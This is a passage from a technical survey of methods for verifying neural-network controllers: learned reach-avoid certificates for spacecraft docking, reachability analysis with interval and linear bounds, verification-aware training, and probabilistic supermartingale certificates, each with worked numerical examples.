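Training penalises each sampled starting state by max(0, V(x) − β + δ₁). It penalises each sampled state that has V(x) ≤ β and lies outside both the goal and the unsafe set by max(0, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + ε + δ₂). Here δ₁ and δ₂ are small margins. The second penalty has ten times the weight of the first because its condition is much harder to meet. With the δ₂ used, the second penalty is zero only if V decreases by at least 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times the decrease the verifier checks for and leaves some slack for states between the samples. Adding several points around each counterexample,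 not just the counterexample itself, discourages the network from correcting its output only at that point.

Step 2 also changes the controller, so the final proof applies to the retrained network rather than the original one from reinforcement learning.

The loop is not guaranteed to end. Each round changes the weights to correct V at finitely many states, which can create violations elsewhere. A network of the chosen size may be unable to represent any valid certificate, or training may get stuck before all penalties reach zero. Mandal and colleagues stop each run after 12 hours.

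A counterexample refutes the proposed V, but the controller may still be correct. For the craft that covers a tenth of its remaining distance at each step, V = −d violates the decrease condition at every distance outside the goal, yet every trajectory arrives. Showing that the controller is at fault requires simulating it from the counterexample and seeing it break the speed limit or circle forever. If the run ends at the time limit, or if a search for a certificate fails, it remains unknown whether the controller is at fault.

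In the later paper *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) also train a controller and a certificate on counterexamples, but they run the verifier only after training. Their certificates are for dissipativity, a property that limits how strongly disturbances can affect a system, rather than for reaching a goal. They certify regions up to 78 times larger than a method based on linear matrix inequalities does.

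### Filters and stages

The loop rarely succeeds at docking on its own. In the experiments, the deputy starts at rest with both coordinates between −a and a, and must keep them between −(a + 1) and a + 1. Mandal and colleagues first tried plain certificates in the style of Edwards and colleagues, which they implemented themselves to make the comparison fairer. One run in five succeeded for a = 1, and none did for larger regions.

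The first improvement is a filter, a few lines of ordinary code around the network that set V to −10 in the goal and to 1.2 in the unsafe set. The condition on unsafe states then holds without the network having to learn it. The verifier checks that from every other state with V(x) ≤ β, the next state is outside the unsafe set and either lies in the goal or has a value lower by at least ε. The filter makes V jump at the edges of these sets, which is allowed in a discrete-time proof.

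The second improvement divides the journey into stages. The first certificate, V₀, covers a small square around the chief. The second stage has a larger starting square, and its goal is to reach the docking region or any state that is safe for the first stage and has V₀(x) ≤ β. The first controller then takes over. Further stages are defined the same way, each with its own controller. A supervisor picks the innermost stage whose starting square contains the deputy and changes controllers at each handover. Every stage takes finitely many steps and avoids the unsafe set, so the whole journey does too.

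The handover must use the sublevel set of V₀ rather than the first stage's starting states. The deputy is at rest in all of those starting states, and it would hardly ever arrive from further out with a velocity of exactly zero. The proof for V₀ covers every state with V₀(x) ≤ β, including those in which the deputy is moving. Each stage's goal is defined using only the previous stage's certificate, because including all earlier certificates would add another network to the verifier's problem at every stage.

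The table gives the number of successful runs out of five and their average time. For staged certificates, the count refers to the last stage, and the time includes the fastest successful run of each earlier stage.

| Starting square | Plain | Filtered | Filtered, in stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 1 m | 1 run, 3.0 h | 5 runs, 1.4 h | not needed |
| a = 2 m | none | 5 runs, 1.9 h | not needed |
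| a = 3 m | none | 2 runs, 1.8 h | 5 runs, 2.6 h (2 stages) |
| a = 4 m | none | none | 5 runs, 1.8 h (2 stages) |
| a = 5 m | none | none | 5 runs, 2.7 h (3 stages) |
| a = 11 m | not tried | not tried | 5 runs, 7.7 h (5 stages) |

For a = 4, all five single-stage runs failed and all five two-stage runs succeeded. However, the two-stage runs used a different kind of controller, made of two networks and a supervisor.

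Mandal and colleagues report a time of a little over 5.7 hours for a = 11, counting only the fastest run at each stage. That is a fair measure for someone who runs five attempts in parallel and stops at the first success, but the total computation is several times greater. Only two of the five runs succeeded at the innermost stage, with a = 3. The largest square extends only 11 m from the chief in each direction, compared with the benchmark's original starting distance of 150 m.

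The proof assumes exact equations, perfect measurements and no disturbances. It guarantees that V decreases by only 10⁻⁷ per step, so even small errors in any of these assumptions could invalidate it. When disturbances are random, the expected value of V must decrease instead, as a later section explains.

### Looking several steps ahead

In a companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to prove arrival without a learned certificate. The distance to the chief, the obvious candidate for V, does not always decrease, because the deputy sometimes moves away before it turns back. They used k-induction, which allows for this by looking k steps ahead from an arbitrary state, with k copies of the network joined in sequence. They use the verifier to check whether either |p₁| + |p₂| or |v₁| + |v₂| is always lower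 by more than ε after k steps.

The original controller, with 256 units per layer, failed this test in many regions for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. From one start about 0.7 m from the chief, it steered the spacecraft steadily away for many steps before turning it round. The smaller network with the new reward steered almost directly to the goal. For this network, they divided the states with positions up to 25 m and velocities up to 0.2 m/s in each coordinate into 25 regions, and split a region further whenever the verifier timed out. This gave 71 regions, and they proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Half of the regions took less than two seconds each, while the slowest took 72 minutes. The regions near the chief were the hardest to verify.

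The property implies only that the deputy moves closer to the chief at some later step. If the distance never fell again, the speed would have to fall by ε repeatedly, which is impossible because speed can't go below zero. This argument requires the property to hold at every state along the way, but the proof doesn't rule out the deputy leaving the region where the verifier checked the property.

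Moving closer at some step is also much weaker than arriving. Suppose the deputy alternates between being 5.1 m away with a speed of 0.1 m/s and 5.0 m away with a speed of 0.2 m/s. Either its distance or its speed falls at every step, but it never docks. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that their property doesn't establish arrival. They leave to future work a second property, which requires that whenever a step brings the deputy closer, it gets closer by more than ε within some number of steps. This cycle also satisfies the second property, so the two together, as formulated, would not prove arrival. Proving arrival takes a single quantity, such as V, that keeps falling until the deputy docks.

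| | Staged certificates | k-induction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions | up to 11 m in each coordinate | up to 25 m in each coordinate |
| Velocities at the start | zero | up to 0.2 m/s in each coordinate |
| Speed limit | proved until docking | not covered |
| Arrival | proved | not proved |
| Controller | five networks and a supervisor | one network |

The k-induction result covers a larger region but establishes much less there. Mandal and colleagues also divided the state space into cells and checked which cells the deputy could move between. They found cycles of cells, even after making the cells smaller, so they couldn't conclude that the deputy arrives.

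### Many vehicles at once

Researchers still use spacecraft docking to test learned methods. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) applies learned value functions to it, a method explained in a later section. Work on certificates has meanwhile turned to systems with many controllers. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) considers groups of robots and platoons of cars, where a single function of all the states would have too many inputs to train or verify.

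They give each vehicle i two functions, a Lyapunov function Vᵢ of its own state and a barrier function hᵢ, which also depends on its neighbours. Vᵢ may rise for a while, as long as the neighbours' values limit the rise. With two cars, for instance, the conditions could be

- dV₁/dt ≤ −1.5V₁ + V₂
- dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 1.5V₂

Adding the inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least half its value, so both cars approach their rest points. In general, the coefficients form a matrix whose off-diagonal entries must be nonnegative and whose eigenvalues must all have negative real parts. The barrier functions satisfy similar inequalities in the opposite direction, so no hᵢ falls below zero while the others are nonnegative. Because the rest point lies inside the goal, this gives a reach-avoid-stay guarantee. It relies on a Lyapunov function in the strict sense, which Mandal and colleagues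 did not use.

Zhou and colleagues train the functions and the controllers with the same kind of loop and also use Marabou as the verifier. They tighten the conditions to allow for the difference between the verifier's discrete time and continuous time, and for errors in a learned model of the vehicles. They measure the model's error on a grid of states, which doesn't by itself bound the error between grid points.

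For a platoon with three following cars, training and verification took about 37 minutes. With six it took two hours, and with 30 the computation didn't finish. Zhou and colleagues reuse the controllers and certificates of the three cars in platoons of up to 300, without further training or verification. They justify this with a theorem about systems of the same structure, but the theorem requires a one-to-one map from the new vehicles into the verified ones, and no such map exists from 300 cars to three.

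The conditions on the matrix can fail as a platoon grows. Suppose each car has the coefficient −1.5 for itself and 1 for the cars directly in front and behind, as in the example above. With three cars, the largest eigenvalue is about −0.09, and the proof works. With four, it is about +0.12, and the proof fails, although the platoon itself may still be stable. If each car's inequality involves only the cars ahead of it, the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, so adding cars does not make the conditions fail. A reuse theorem for long platoons would need an assumption of this kind.

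In the simulations, a leader and three follower robots steer around three round obstacles. The theory is supposed to guarantee global stability under a locally Lipschitz controller, but the loop argument shows that this is impossible when there is an obstacle to avoid. A valid pair of certificates must therefore leave out some of the starting states behind each obstacle. This problem does not arise for the cars in a platoon, because they only have to keep their distance along a line.

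## Quadrotor and unicycle: computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis doesn't need the invariant or certificate that a person or program had to find for each of the proofs so far. It starts from the set of all possible initial states and computes the set of states the closed loop can reach after each step, up to a chosen horizon. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, no trajectory enters the unsafe set within the horizon. If the last set lies inside the goal, every trajectory is in the goal at the horizon. The four general-purpose tools in the cruise-control comparison used this method.

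Computing the exact reachable set usually takes too much computation when a neural network controls the system. The tools therefore compute an enclosure, a simple shape such as a box that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones too. If the enclosures up to a given time step don't overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe up to that step. If any do, the result is inconclusive, because the states in the overlap may be unreachable.

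A finite horizon is enough for a reach-avoid specification, which ends on arrival. The step at which the enclosure lies inside the goal also gives a usable deadline, unlike the docking certificate's bound of 110 million steps. Safety without a time limit is harder to establish with this method.

### Three steps by hand

Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall, and at each step it moves max(0, 0.5x − 0.5) metres towards the wall. This controller is a network with a single rectified unit, and the closed loop is

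x(k+1) = x(k) − max(0, 0.5x(k) − 0.5).

The robot starts between 2 and 3 m from the wall. Its goal is the range from 0.5 to 1.5 m, and it must never reach x ≤ 0. When it is more than 1 m from the wall, each step halves its distance to the 1 m mark. At 1 m or less, it stands still. It reaches the goal after two steps and never touches the wall.

Interval arithmetic computes a range for each quantity in turn. For x between 2 and 3, the unit's output lies between 0.5 and 1. The smallest possible next distance is 2 − 1 = 1, and the largest is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. For x between 1 and 2.5, the output lies between 0 and 0.75, so the next range is 0.25 to 2.5. In the third step, the largest output is again 0.75, so the lower end falls to −0.5.

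| Step | True range | Interval arithmetic | Interval arithmetic on ten pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 2.5 | 1.45 to 2.05 |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.25 to 2.5 | 1.15 to 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.125 to 1.25 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.96 to 1.41 |

The enclosure at step 3 includes the wall, but this is a false alarm. The lower end combines the smallest distance with the largest move, although the robot makes its largest move only when it is furthest away. Interval arithmetic treats the two quantities as independent, even though both depend on the same x. The true range halves at each step, while the computed range grows by half in the first two steps. Its upper end also stays at 2.5, so the calculation never proves that the robot arrives.

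Splitting the starting range reduces the error because, within a short piece, the smallest distance and the largest move come close to occurring together. With two pieces, the enclosure at step 3 stays clear of the wall, but the false alarm returns at step 4. With ten pieces, the enclosure at step 3 lies inside the goal, which proves the whole reach-avoid specification. If we continued in order to prove safety forever, even ten pieces would raise a false alarm at step 9. Like sampling, splitting becomes impractical with more dimensions.

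### Bounds that remember where they came from

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on x that interval arithmetic loses. The best-known version, CROWN, bounds each quantity from above and below by linear functions of the input and substitutes numbers only at the end.

When the robot's distance x is between 2 and 3 m, the unit's input z = 0.5x − 0.5 is always positive, so the unit outputs z. The next distance is x − (0.5x − 0.5) = 0.5x + 0.5, which lies between 1.5 and 2 m. This bound is exact, and it stays exact in the following steps.

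A unit that can be either on or off needs an approximation. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α from 0 to 1.

Suppose the robot starts between 0.5 and 3 m, so that z lies between −0.25 and 1. The upper line becomes 0.4x − 0.2, so the next distance is at least 0.6x + 0.2, which is never below 0.5. With α = 1, the lower line gives a next distance of at most 0.5x + 0.5, which is never above 2. The true range is also 0.5 to 2. Interval arithmetic would give −0.5 to 3, and choosing α = 0 would also raise the upper bound to 3.

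In a network with many layers, the method works backward from the output to the input. It replaces each rectified unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient in the expression so far. One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

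The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this method. The α refers to optimising the slopes of the lower lines, and the β to a technique for splitting units into their "on" and "off" cases. The tutorial describes the usual procedure for control problems:

1. Search for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points.
2. If there is none, compute linear bounds once over the whole input box.
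3. If these are inconclusive, split the box and bound each piece, and keep splitting the pieces that remain inconclusive.

A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier can split a box along the variable with the largest product of box width and linear-bound slope, since narrowing that variable's range is likely to help most.

### Boxes that grow when nothing else does

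Even exact bounds for each step don't prevent errors from building up over many steps. For example, suppose a system rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step, and its starting states form a square with sides parallel to the axes. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates this whole box, including its empty corners. After eight steps the original square is back where it started, but its enclosure is 16 times as wide.

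A tool can avoid this wrapping effect by bounding several steps together, as one long calculation from the earlier state. But the expressions then become larger and take more computation to bound. As a compromise, the tool can bound most steps individually and occasionally go back to an earlier enclosure to bound several steps together.

Taylor models avoid much of the problem by storing more than a box. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, write the current state as c + Az plus a small interval for the remaining error, where c is a vector, A is a matrix, and z contains the normalised starting state and the time. For the rotating square, A rotates and no precision is lost.

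Their tool, DiffReach, computes linear bounds for the network's output with CROWN and expresses them in the same form. It then follows the differential equation through many short time steps while the input stays constant, so the enclosure also covers the states between control actions. Earlier tools also combined Taylor models with CROWN, but they typically converted the state to a box before each pass through the network, which discards A.

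### Backwards from the obstacle

Forward analysis can fail for a different reason when trajectories pass an obstacle on both sides. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, trained a network to steer a ground robot around a square obstacle at the origin. Every trajectory that starts in a square centred at (−5, 1) passes above the obstacle, and forward analysis proves safety. When the starting square is centred at (−5, 0), some trajectories pass above and others below. A single box that contains both groups also covers the obstacle, however tight the bounds on the network are.

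Splitting the starting square into an upper and a lower part would help only if the split followed the network's dividing line, which is hard to locate. Rober and colleagues instead worked backwards from the obstacle and computed which states lead into it. None of those states was in the starting square, so the robot was safe. This took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the failed forward analysis.

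A robot exactly on the dividing line need not hit the obstacle. The velocity field that the network imitates is zero at (−2, 0), so a robot following it along the axis would stop there. Stopping satisfies the safety specification, but the robot never gets past the obstacle, which is consistent with the loop argument.

A network cannot simply run in reverse. A rectified unit outputs zero for every negative input, so its output doesn't determine its input, and many weight matrices have no inverse. Bak and Tran's backward search avoided this by rounding the network's inputs to a grid. Rober and colleagues leave the network unchanged and use forward tools in four steps:

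1. Ignore the network, and find a box containing all states from which some permitted input leads to the target.
2. Bound the network over this box.
3. For each state variable, find the smallest and largest values in the box from which an input within these bounds leads to the target.
4. Take the resulting box as the new target, and repeat.

The robot and wall example takes only one round. For starts up to 3 m, the robot moves at most 1 m per step, so only states with x ≤ 1 could lead to x ≤ 0. But at x ≤ 1 the unit outputs zero, so the robot stands still. So no state outside the wall leads into it, which proves safety for any number of steps.

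With linear dynamics, the third step consists of linear programs, which are fast to solve. Errors accumulate here too. In a test with two state variables, the final box had about 25 times the area of the tightest possible box when the algorithm handled each time step separately. Including the constraints from all later time steps reduced this to about six times and, after the programmers sped up the code, took no extra computing time.

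Careful splitting made an even larger difference for a linear quadrotor model with six state variables. Dividing each variable's range into five pieces produced 15,625 boxes, which took 1,365 seconds to analyze. Rober and colleagues then simulated random states to estimate which ones lead to the target, and split only where the bounds extended far beyond those states. With a limit of 750 boxes, the analysis took 28 seconds. However, their target contains only states in which every velocity component is at most 1, so the proof covers all collisions only if the vehicle cannot fly faster than that.

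Backward analysis also exposed a flaw that tests from the chosen starting square would have missed. In another version of the ground robot, the network outputs a heading between 0 and 2π. Behind the obstacle, the correct heading is close to 0 just above the axis and close to 2π just below it. Since the network is continuous, it outputs π somewhere in between, which turns the robot round and sends it back into the obstacle. The robot was still safe from the chosen starting square, which is on the other side of the obstacle. Rober and colleagues point out that headings between −π and π would have moved the flaw to the starting square's side.

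This kind of backward analysis takes the controller as given. Hamilton–Jacobi value functions, covered in a later section, can identify the states from which some controller could keep the system safe.

### Training a policy that is easy to verify

Two policies can behave almost identically and still differ greatly in how tightly a fast verifier can bound them. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, therefore compute enclosures during training. In each round, CROWN encloses the states at every step up to the horizon, and the training loss depends on these boxes:

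- the distance from the centre of each box to the centre of the goal;
- the overlap of each box with the goal, which training rewards, and with the obstacles, which it penalises;
- the volume of each box;
- optionally, the change from one box to the next late in the trajectory, to encourage an invariant set.

CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve them. Unlike the learn-and-check loop used for docking, this method needs neither a certificate nor counterexamples. The overlap and its gradient are both zero while a box is far from the goal, so the distance term is needed to give gradient descent a direction. None of the terms is a hard constraint, so only the final enclosures can show whether the policy meets the specification.

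The first experiment is a unicycle in discrete time, which has to get from near (0, 1) to a goal around (7, 7) past two obstacles. The policy has three hidden layers, of 16, 32 and 16 units. Over 24 steps, neither the sampled trajectories nor the enclosures touch an obstacle. (The weights printed for this experiment reward overlap with the obstacles and penalise overlap with the goal. This is presumably a misprint, since those for the quadrotor have the expected signs.)

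A linear policy with a constant term, trained the same way, also avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its enclosures overlapped one of them. An earlier training method, which estimates gradients numerically, did not work well on the unicycle. Both methods worked on a simpler oscillator, where training took 45 seconds with CROWN and 188 seconds with the earlier method.

The quadrotor model has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, with some drag and coupling between directions. The vehicle starts anywhere in a cube with side length 1, with each velocity component between −0.5 and 0.5. The computed enclosures of its reachable states avoid two spherical obstacles at all 20 steps, each of 0.4 time units. Chaudhury and colleagues use sampled trajectories, rather than a final box inside the goal, as evidence that the vehicle reaches the goal, so their result proves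 avoidance but not reach-avoid.

To isolate the effect of the volume term, they trained two unicycle policies, one with a weight of 4 on this term and the other with 0.05. Their sampled behaviour was nearly the same, but the first had much tighter enclosures. This suggests that the volume term tightens the enclosures, but both policies trained on CROWN's bounds, so neither represents ordinary training with verification afterwards.

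Shen and Chou make that comparison by training controllers and learned models for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, with and without a penalty on the size of the enclosures. On 1,000 random starting boxes, the penalty reduced accuracy slightly and made the enclosures much tighter. Li and colleagues report a similar benefit for a different specification. In a planar quadrotor task, a model trained on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

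### How far the methods reach

The table compares the larger experiments. "Size only" means the test measured how tight the enclosure was but did not check it against an obstacle or a goal.

| Source | System | State variables | Horizon | Established |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rober and colleagues | linear quadrotor | 6 | 6 steps of 1 s | avoids one obstacle |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | quadrotor | 6 | 20 steps of 0.4 | avoids two obstacles |
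| Shen and Chou | arm with ten joints | 40 | 100 steps of 0.01 s | size only |
| Shen and Chou | six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 100 steps of 0.02 s | size only |

On a single graphics card, DiffReach enclosed the reachable states of the six quadrotors in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 sampled trajectories. Samples can miss extreme states, so the true excess is smaller.

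The arm was harder to enclose tightly. The enclosure of its tip was 0.84 wide in one direction, compared with 0.48 for the samples, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the 0.84 only to 0.74.

These horizons are short, two seconds for the quadrotors and one for the arm. In a separate test of a quadrotor with a neural controller, Shen and Chou extended the horizon to five times its usual length. The median ratio of the enclosure's volume to the sampled set's volume rose from 1.9 to 18.6. That median excludes the 42% of cases in which the enclosure became infinitely large. Splitting into eight pieces lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

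The speed also makes it possible to check plans while a robot is moving. Shen and Chou's planner computes enclosures for many candidate plans and penalises those whose enclosures are large or touch the unsafe set. On a real robot arm, it produced about ten plans a second. The enclosures are valid only for the learned model of the object's motion.

The α,β-CROWN tutorial covers more kinds of specification but is a guide rather than a benchmark. It shows how to use one program to compute reachable sets for safety over a finite horizon and to check Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. Its reachability examples have only one or two state variables.

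The annual ARCH-COMP competition runs tools for neural-network control systems on shared benchmarks. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year, for instance by JuliaReach on TORA, a benchmark with four state variables. Four tools took part in 2026, one fewer than in 2025, and the number of benchmarks remained at 12.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) verifies reach-avoid specifications by repeated splitting and uses nine of the 2025 benchmarks. It first replaces each differential equation with a step-by-step approximation, following the organisers' guidance. A proof for the approximation applies to the original system only with a bound on the approximation error.

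### Past the horizon

A reachability proof can cover unlimited time if one enclosure lies inside an earlier one. If the enclosure computed from a box S is contained in S, then every state in S leads back into S, so S is forward invariant and no further steps need to be computed.

In the example with the wall, let the robot start anywhere between 1 and 3 m. Linear bounds give ranges of 1 to 2 m, 1 to 1.5 m and 1 to 1.25 m for the first three steps. The second range lies inside the goal, and the third lies inside the second. The robot therefore reaches the goal within two steps and stays there forever, which is a reach-avoid-stay guarantee. Starting from a larger set can make the proof easier. If the robot started between 2 and 3 m, the ranges would move towards 1 m without any of them containing the next, and the test would fail.

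The same idea works backwards. If every state that leads into the target in one step is already inside it, no trajectory can enter the target from outside, however long it runs. This was true in the wall example and for the linear quadrotor, where Rober and colleagues could stop after the first backward step.

Chaudhury and colleagues used the fourth term of their loss to obtain an invariant set for a unicycle. The enclosure at step 23 lay inside the one at step 22, so the vehicle never leaves the step-22 enclosure once it has entered. This set extends from 8.4 to 13.9 in one direction and from −0.55 to 0.46 in the other. It is more than five times as long as the goal, a square with sides of 1 centred at (12, 0). The set is well clear of both obstacles, so the vehicle is safe from step 22 onwards, but the vehicle could still leave the goal after reaching it.

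## Controllers in random environments: bounding the probability of failure

The proofs so far either ignore disturbances or cover the worst disturbance within a known limit. Requiring safety in the worst case can be too strict when disturbances are random, as with wind. Suppose a robot is d metres from its dock. At each step it moves one metre closer with probability 2/3, and with probability 1/3 a gust pushes it one metre further away. It starts at most 3 m from the dock, and there is a ledge at 10 m. From 3 m, seven gusts in a row would push it off the ledge, so it violates the reach-avoid specification of the earlier sections. But the probability that it reaches the ledge before the dock from 3 m is only 7/1023, or about 0.7%, by a standard formula for random walks.

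The specification therefore requires that, from every starting state, the system reach the goal before the unsafe set with probability at least some threshold p. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) proved claims of this kind for neural-network controllers, with no time limit on reaching the goal. The next state in their setting is f(x, π(x), ω), where ω is a random disturbance drawn independently at each step from a known distribution.

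The probability refers only to the disturbances, and the threshold applies to each starting state separately. A controller that succeeds in 99% of test runs can still fail every time from one rare starting state, which violates the specification for any p above zero. The claim also depends on the assumed distribution being accurate. For example, the zeppelin controller from an earlier section failed only under rare gust sequences, so it might meet a probabilistic specification that assumes independent gusts. That result would apply to real gusts only if they were independent, and consecutive gusts in a storm usually are not.

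### A function that falls on average

With random disturbances, the sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function no longer confine trajectories, because an unlucky disturbance can raise the function's value. Žikelić and colleagues require the value to fall only on average. Their reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V with these properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state;
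- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- for some ε > 0, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε at every state x outside the goal with V(x) < 1/(1 − p).

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never above its present value. The docking certificate had similar conditions, but it only required V to be higher on the unsafe states than on the starting states, by any amount. Here the ratio between the two levels determines the bound on the probability of failure.

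For the robot, one choice is V = 1.5^(d − 3), which is at most 1 at the starting distances. A gust multiplies V by 1.5 and a step towards the dock divides it by 1.5, so the expected next value is (1/3 · 1.5 + 2/3 · 1/1.5)V ≈ 0.944V, a decrease of about 5.6%. Outside the dock V is at least 0.44, so the expected decrease is at least ε ≈ 0.025. At the ledge V = 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/17.1 ≈ 94.1%. With 1.9 in place of 1.5, V still decreases on average and the guarantee rises to 98.9%. The true probability of success from 3 m is 99.3%, so a modest guarantee may be due to a poor choice of V rather than a poor controller.

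### From an average to a probability

To prove that the four conditions suffice, we let λ = 1/(1 − p), fix a starting state, and stop the process as soon as the state is in the goal or V is at least λ.

The process stops with probability 1. Until it stops, V loses at least ε per step on average, but it starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero. The expected number of steps is therefore at most 1/ε. (For the robot this gives about 41 steps, although it needs only about 9 on average.)

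Let q be the probability that V has reached λ within k steps. The expected value of V when the process stops or after k steps, whichever comes first, is at most its starting value, and so at most 1. The runs in which V has reached λ contribute at least qλ to this expectation, and the other runs contribute at least zero. Hence qλ ≤ 1, so q is at most 1/λ = 1 − p. Since this bound holds for every k, it also holds over unlimited time. This is the maximal inequality for non-negative supermartingales.

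So with probability at least p, the process stops in the goal and V stays below λ until it does. Every unsafe state has V ≥ λ, so the trajectory has not entered the unsafe set before stopping.

The proof uses V ≥ 0 twice. Without that condition, V could reach λ in 99% of runs and still decrease on average, as long as it fell to a large enough negative value in the other 1%. The bound cannot be improved in general, because a process that jumps from 1 to λ with probability 1/λ, and otherwise to 0, meets it exactly.

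A guarantee of p = 0.9 requires V to be at least 10 on the unsafe set, p = 0.99 requires 100, and p = 0.999999 requires a million. For p = 1, V would have to be infinite there, so Žikelić and colleagues exclude that case unless the unsafe set is empty. Their certificate therefore cannot guarantee with probability 1 that a system avoids a nonempty unsafe set, even if the system is certain to avoid it.

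For safety alone, they suggest treating the goal as empty. The decrease ε then has to be zero, because a non-negative function can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever. With ε = 0, the conditions become those of the stochastic barrier certificates that Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas published in 2007.

### Checking infinitely many states

Žikelić and colleagues represent V and the controller as neural networks and train both in a learn-and-check loop like the one for docking. Their verifier has to check infinitely many states, and each check involves an expected value that has no closed form.

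The verifier bounds the expected next value of V by dividing the range of the disturbance into cells, finding an upper bound for the next value on each cell by interval arithmetic, and averaging these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. For example, let the next value be (1 + ω)², with ω uniform between −1 and 1. The true expectation is 4/3. With two cells, the upper bounds are 1 and 4, so the estimate is 2.5; with 20 cells, it is 1.435. The estimate is never below the true expectation, so it cannot make an invalid certificate look valid.

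To cover all states, the verifier checks a grid and uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by a distance s changes its output by at most L·s. Here the distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their coordinates. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of V, of the system's equations and of the controller, and suppose that every state is within τ of a grid point. Moving from a grid point to a state near it changes V by at most τL_V, and changes the expected next value by at most τL_V·L_f(L_π + 1). The decrease condition therefore holds everywhere if at every relevant grid point

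expected next value of V < V − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

Interval arithmetic over whole cells takes care of the starting and unsafe states.

The number of cells rises steeply with dimension. Because the differences in n coordinates add up, each cell can be at most 2τ/n wide. For a region with sides of length 3 and τ = 0.01, this means 150 cells in one dimension, 90,000 in two, 91 million in three and 130 billion in four.

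A higher probability also requires a finer grid. The simplest benchmark in the 2022 paper is a linear system with two state variables, each between −1.5 and 1.5. The unsafe set is 1.15 away from the nearest starting state, and V has to rise from at most 1 to at least λ over that distance, so L_V is at least (λ − 1)/1.15. At a starting state outside the goal, V is at most 1 and its expected next value is at least 0, so the check can succeed only if τK < 1. A uniform grid then needs at least 550 cells for p = 0.9 and at least 6.8 trillion for p = 0.999999. The verifier may need many more, because it uses an upper bound on the networks' Lipschitz constants, the product of one number per layer, which is often far too large.

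In the original experiments, with a limit of three hours per run, Žikelić and colleagues proved modest probabilities: 93.3% for the linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum with noise, and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. They compared this with an extension of an older method, which first proves that the system reaches its goal with probability 1 and then determines how high the function is on the unsafe states. The extension proved 83.4% for the linear system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and gave no result for the obstacle task.

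They also started from controllers with only a fifth of the usual initial training. Learning V alone failed on all three tasks. When the loop could also change the controller, it proved thresholds of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. The 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% from the better-trained controller, but these figures are the highest thresholds at which a run happened to succeed, so they don't show which controller is better.

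### Taking logarithms

For the robot, V = 1.5^(d − 3) is nearly flat at the dock and steep at the ledge, but its logarithm is a straight line with a slope of about 0.41. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, make use of this by training a network W to play the part of log V. Their conditions are:

- W(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
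- W(x) ≥ log(1/(1 − p)) at every unsafe state;
- for some ε > 0, the logarithm of the expected value of e^W after one step is at most W(x) − ε, at every state x outside the goal with W(x) < log(1/(1 − p)).

If W meets these conditions, e^W is a reach-avoid supermartingale, so the earlier proof applies. For p = 0.999999, W has to rise by only 13.8, while V has to rise by almost a million.

The third condition is stricter than requiring the average of W to fall, since by Jensen's inequality log E[e^W] is never below E[W]. (The paper says the condition is easier to satisfy, which must be a mistake.) The strictness is necessary. If W fell by 1 with probability 0.9 and rose by 5 with probability 0.1 at each step, its average would fall by 0.4 per step, but E[e^W] would grow about fifteenfold per step.

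Working with W = log V makes the check easier because it changes how the verifier allows for the gaps between grid points. The ordinary check subtracts the same amount, τK, everywhere, and K depends on the steepest part of V, close to the unsafe set. With logarithms, moving from a grid point to a nearby state multiplies the expected value of e^W by at most e^(τK), where K now comes from the much smaller slope of W. The allowance is therefore a percentage of V, so it is small where V is small.

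In an example with p = 0.9999, K = 20 for the logarithmic certificate, τ = 0.001 and W = 5, V is e⁵ ≈ 148.4. The ordinary check would require an expected next value below −51.6, which a non-negative function can't have. The logarithmic check requires a value below 145.5. The ordinary check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each direction to get the same result.

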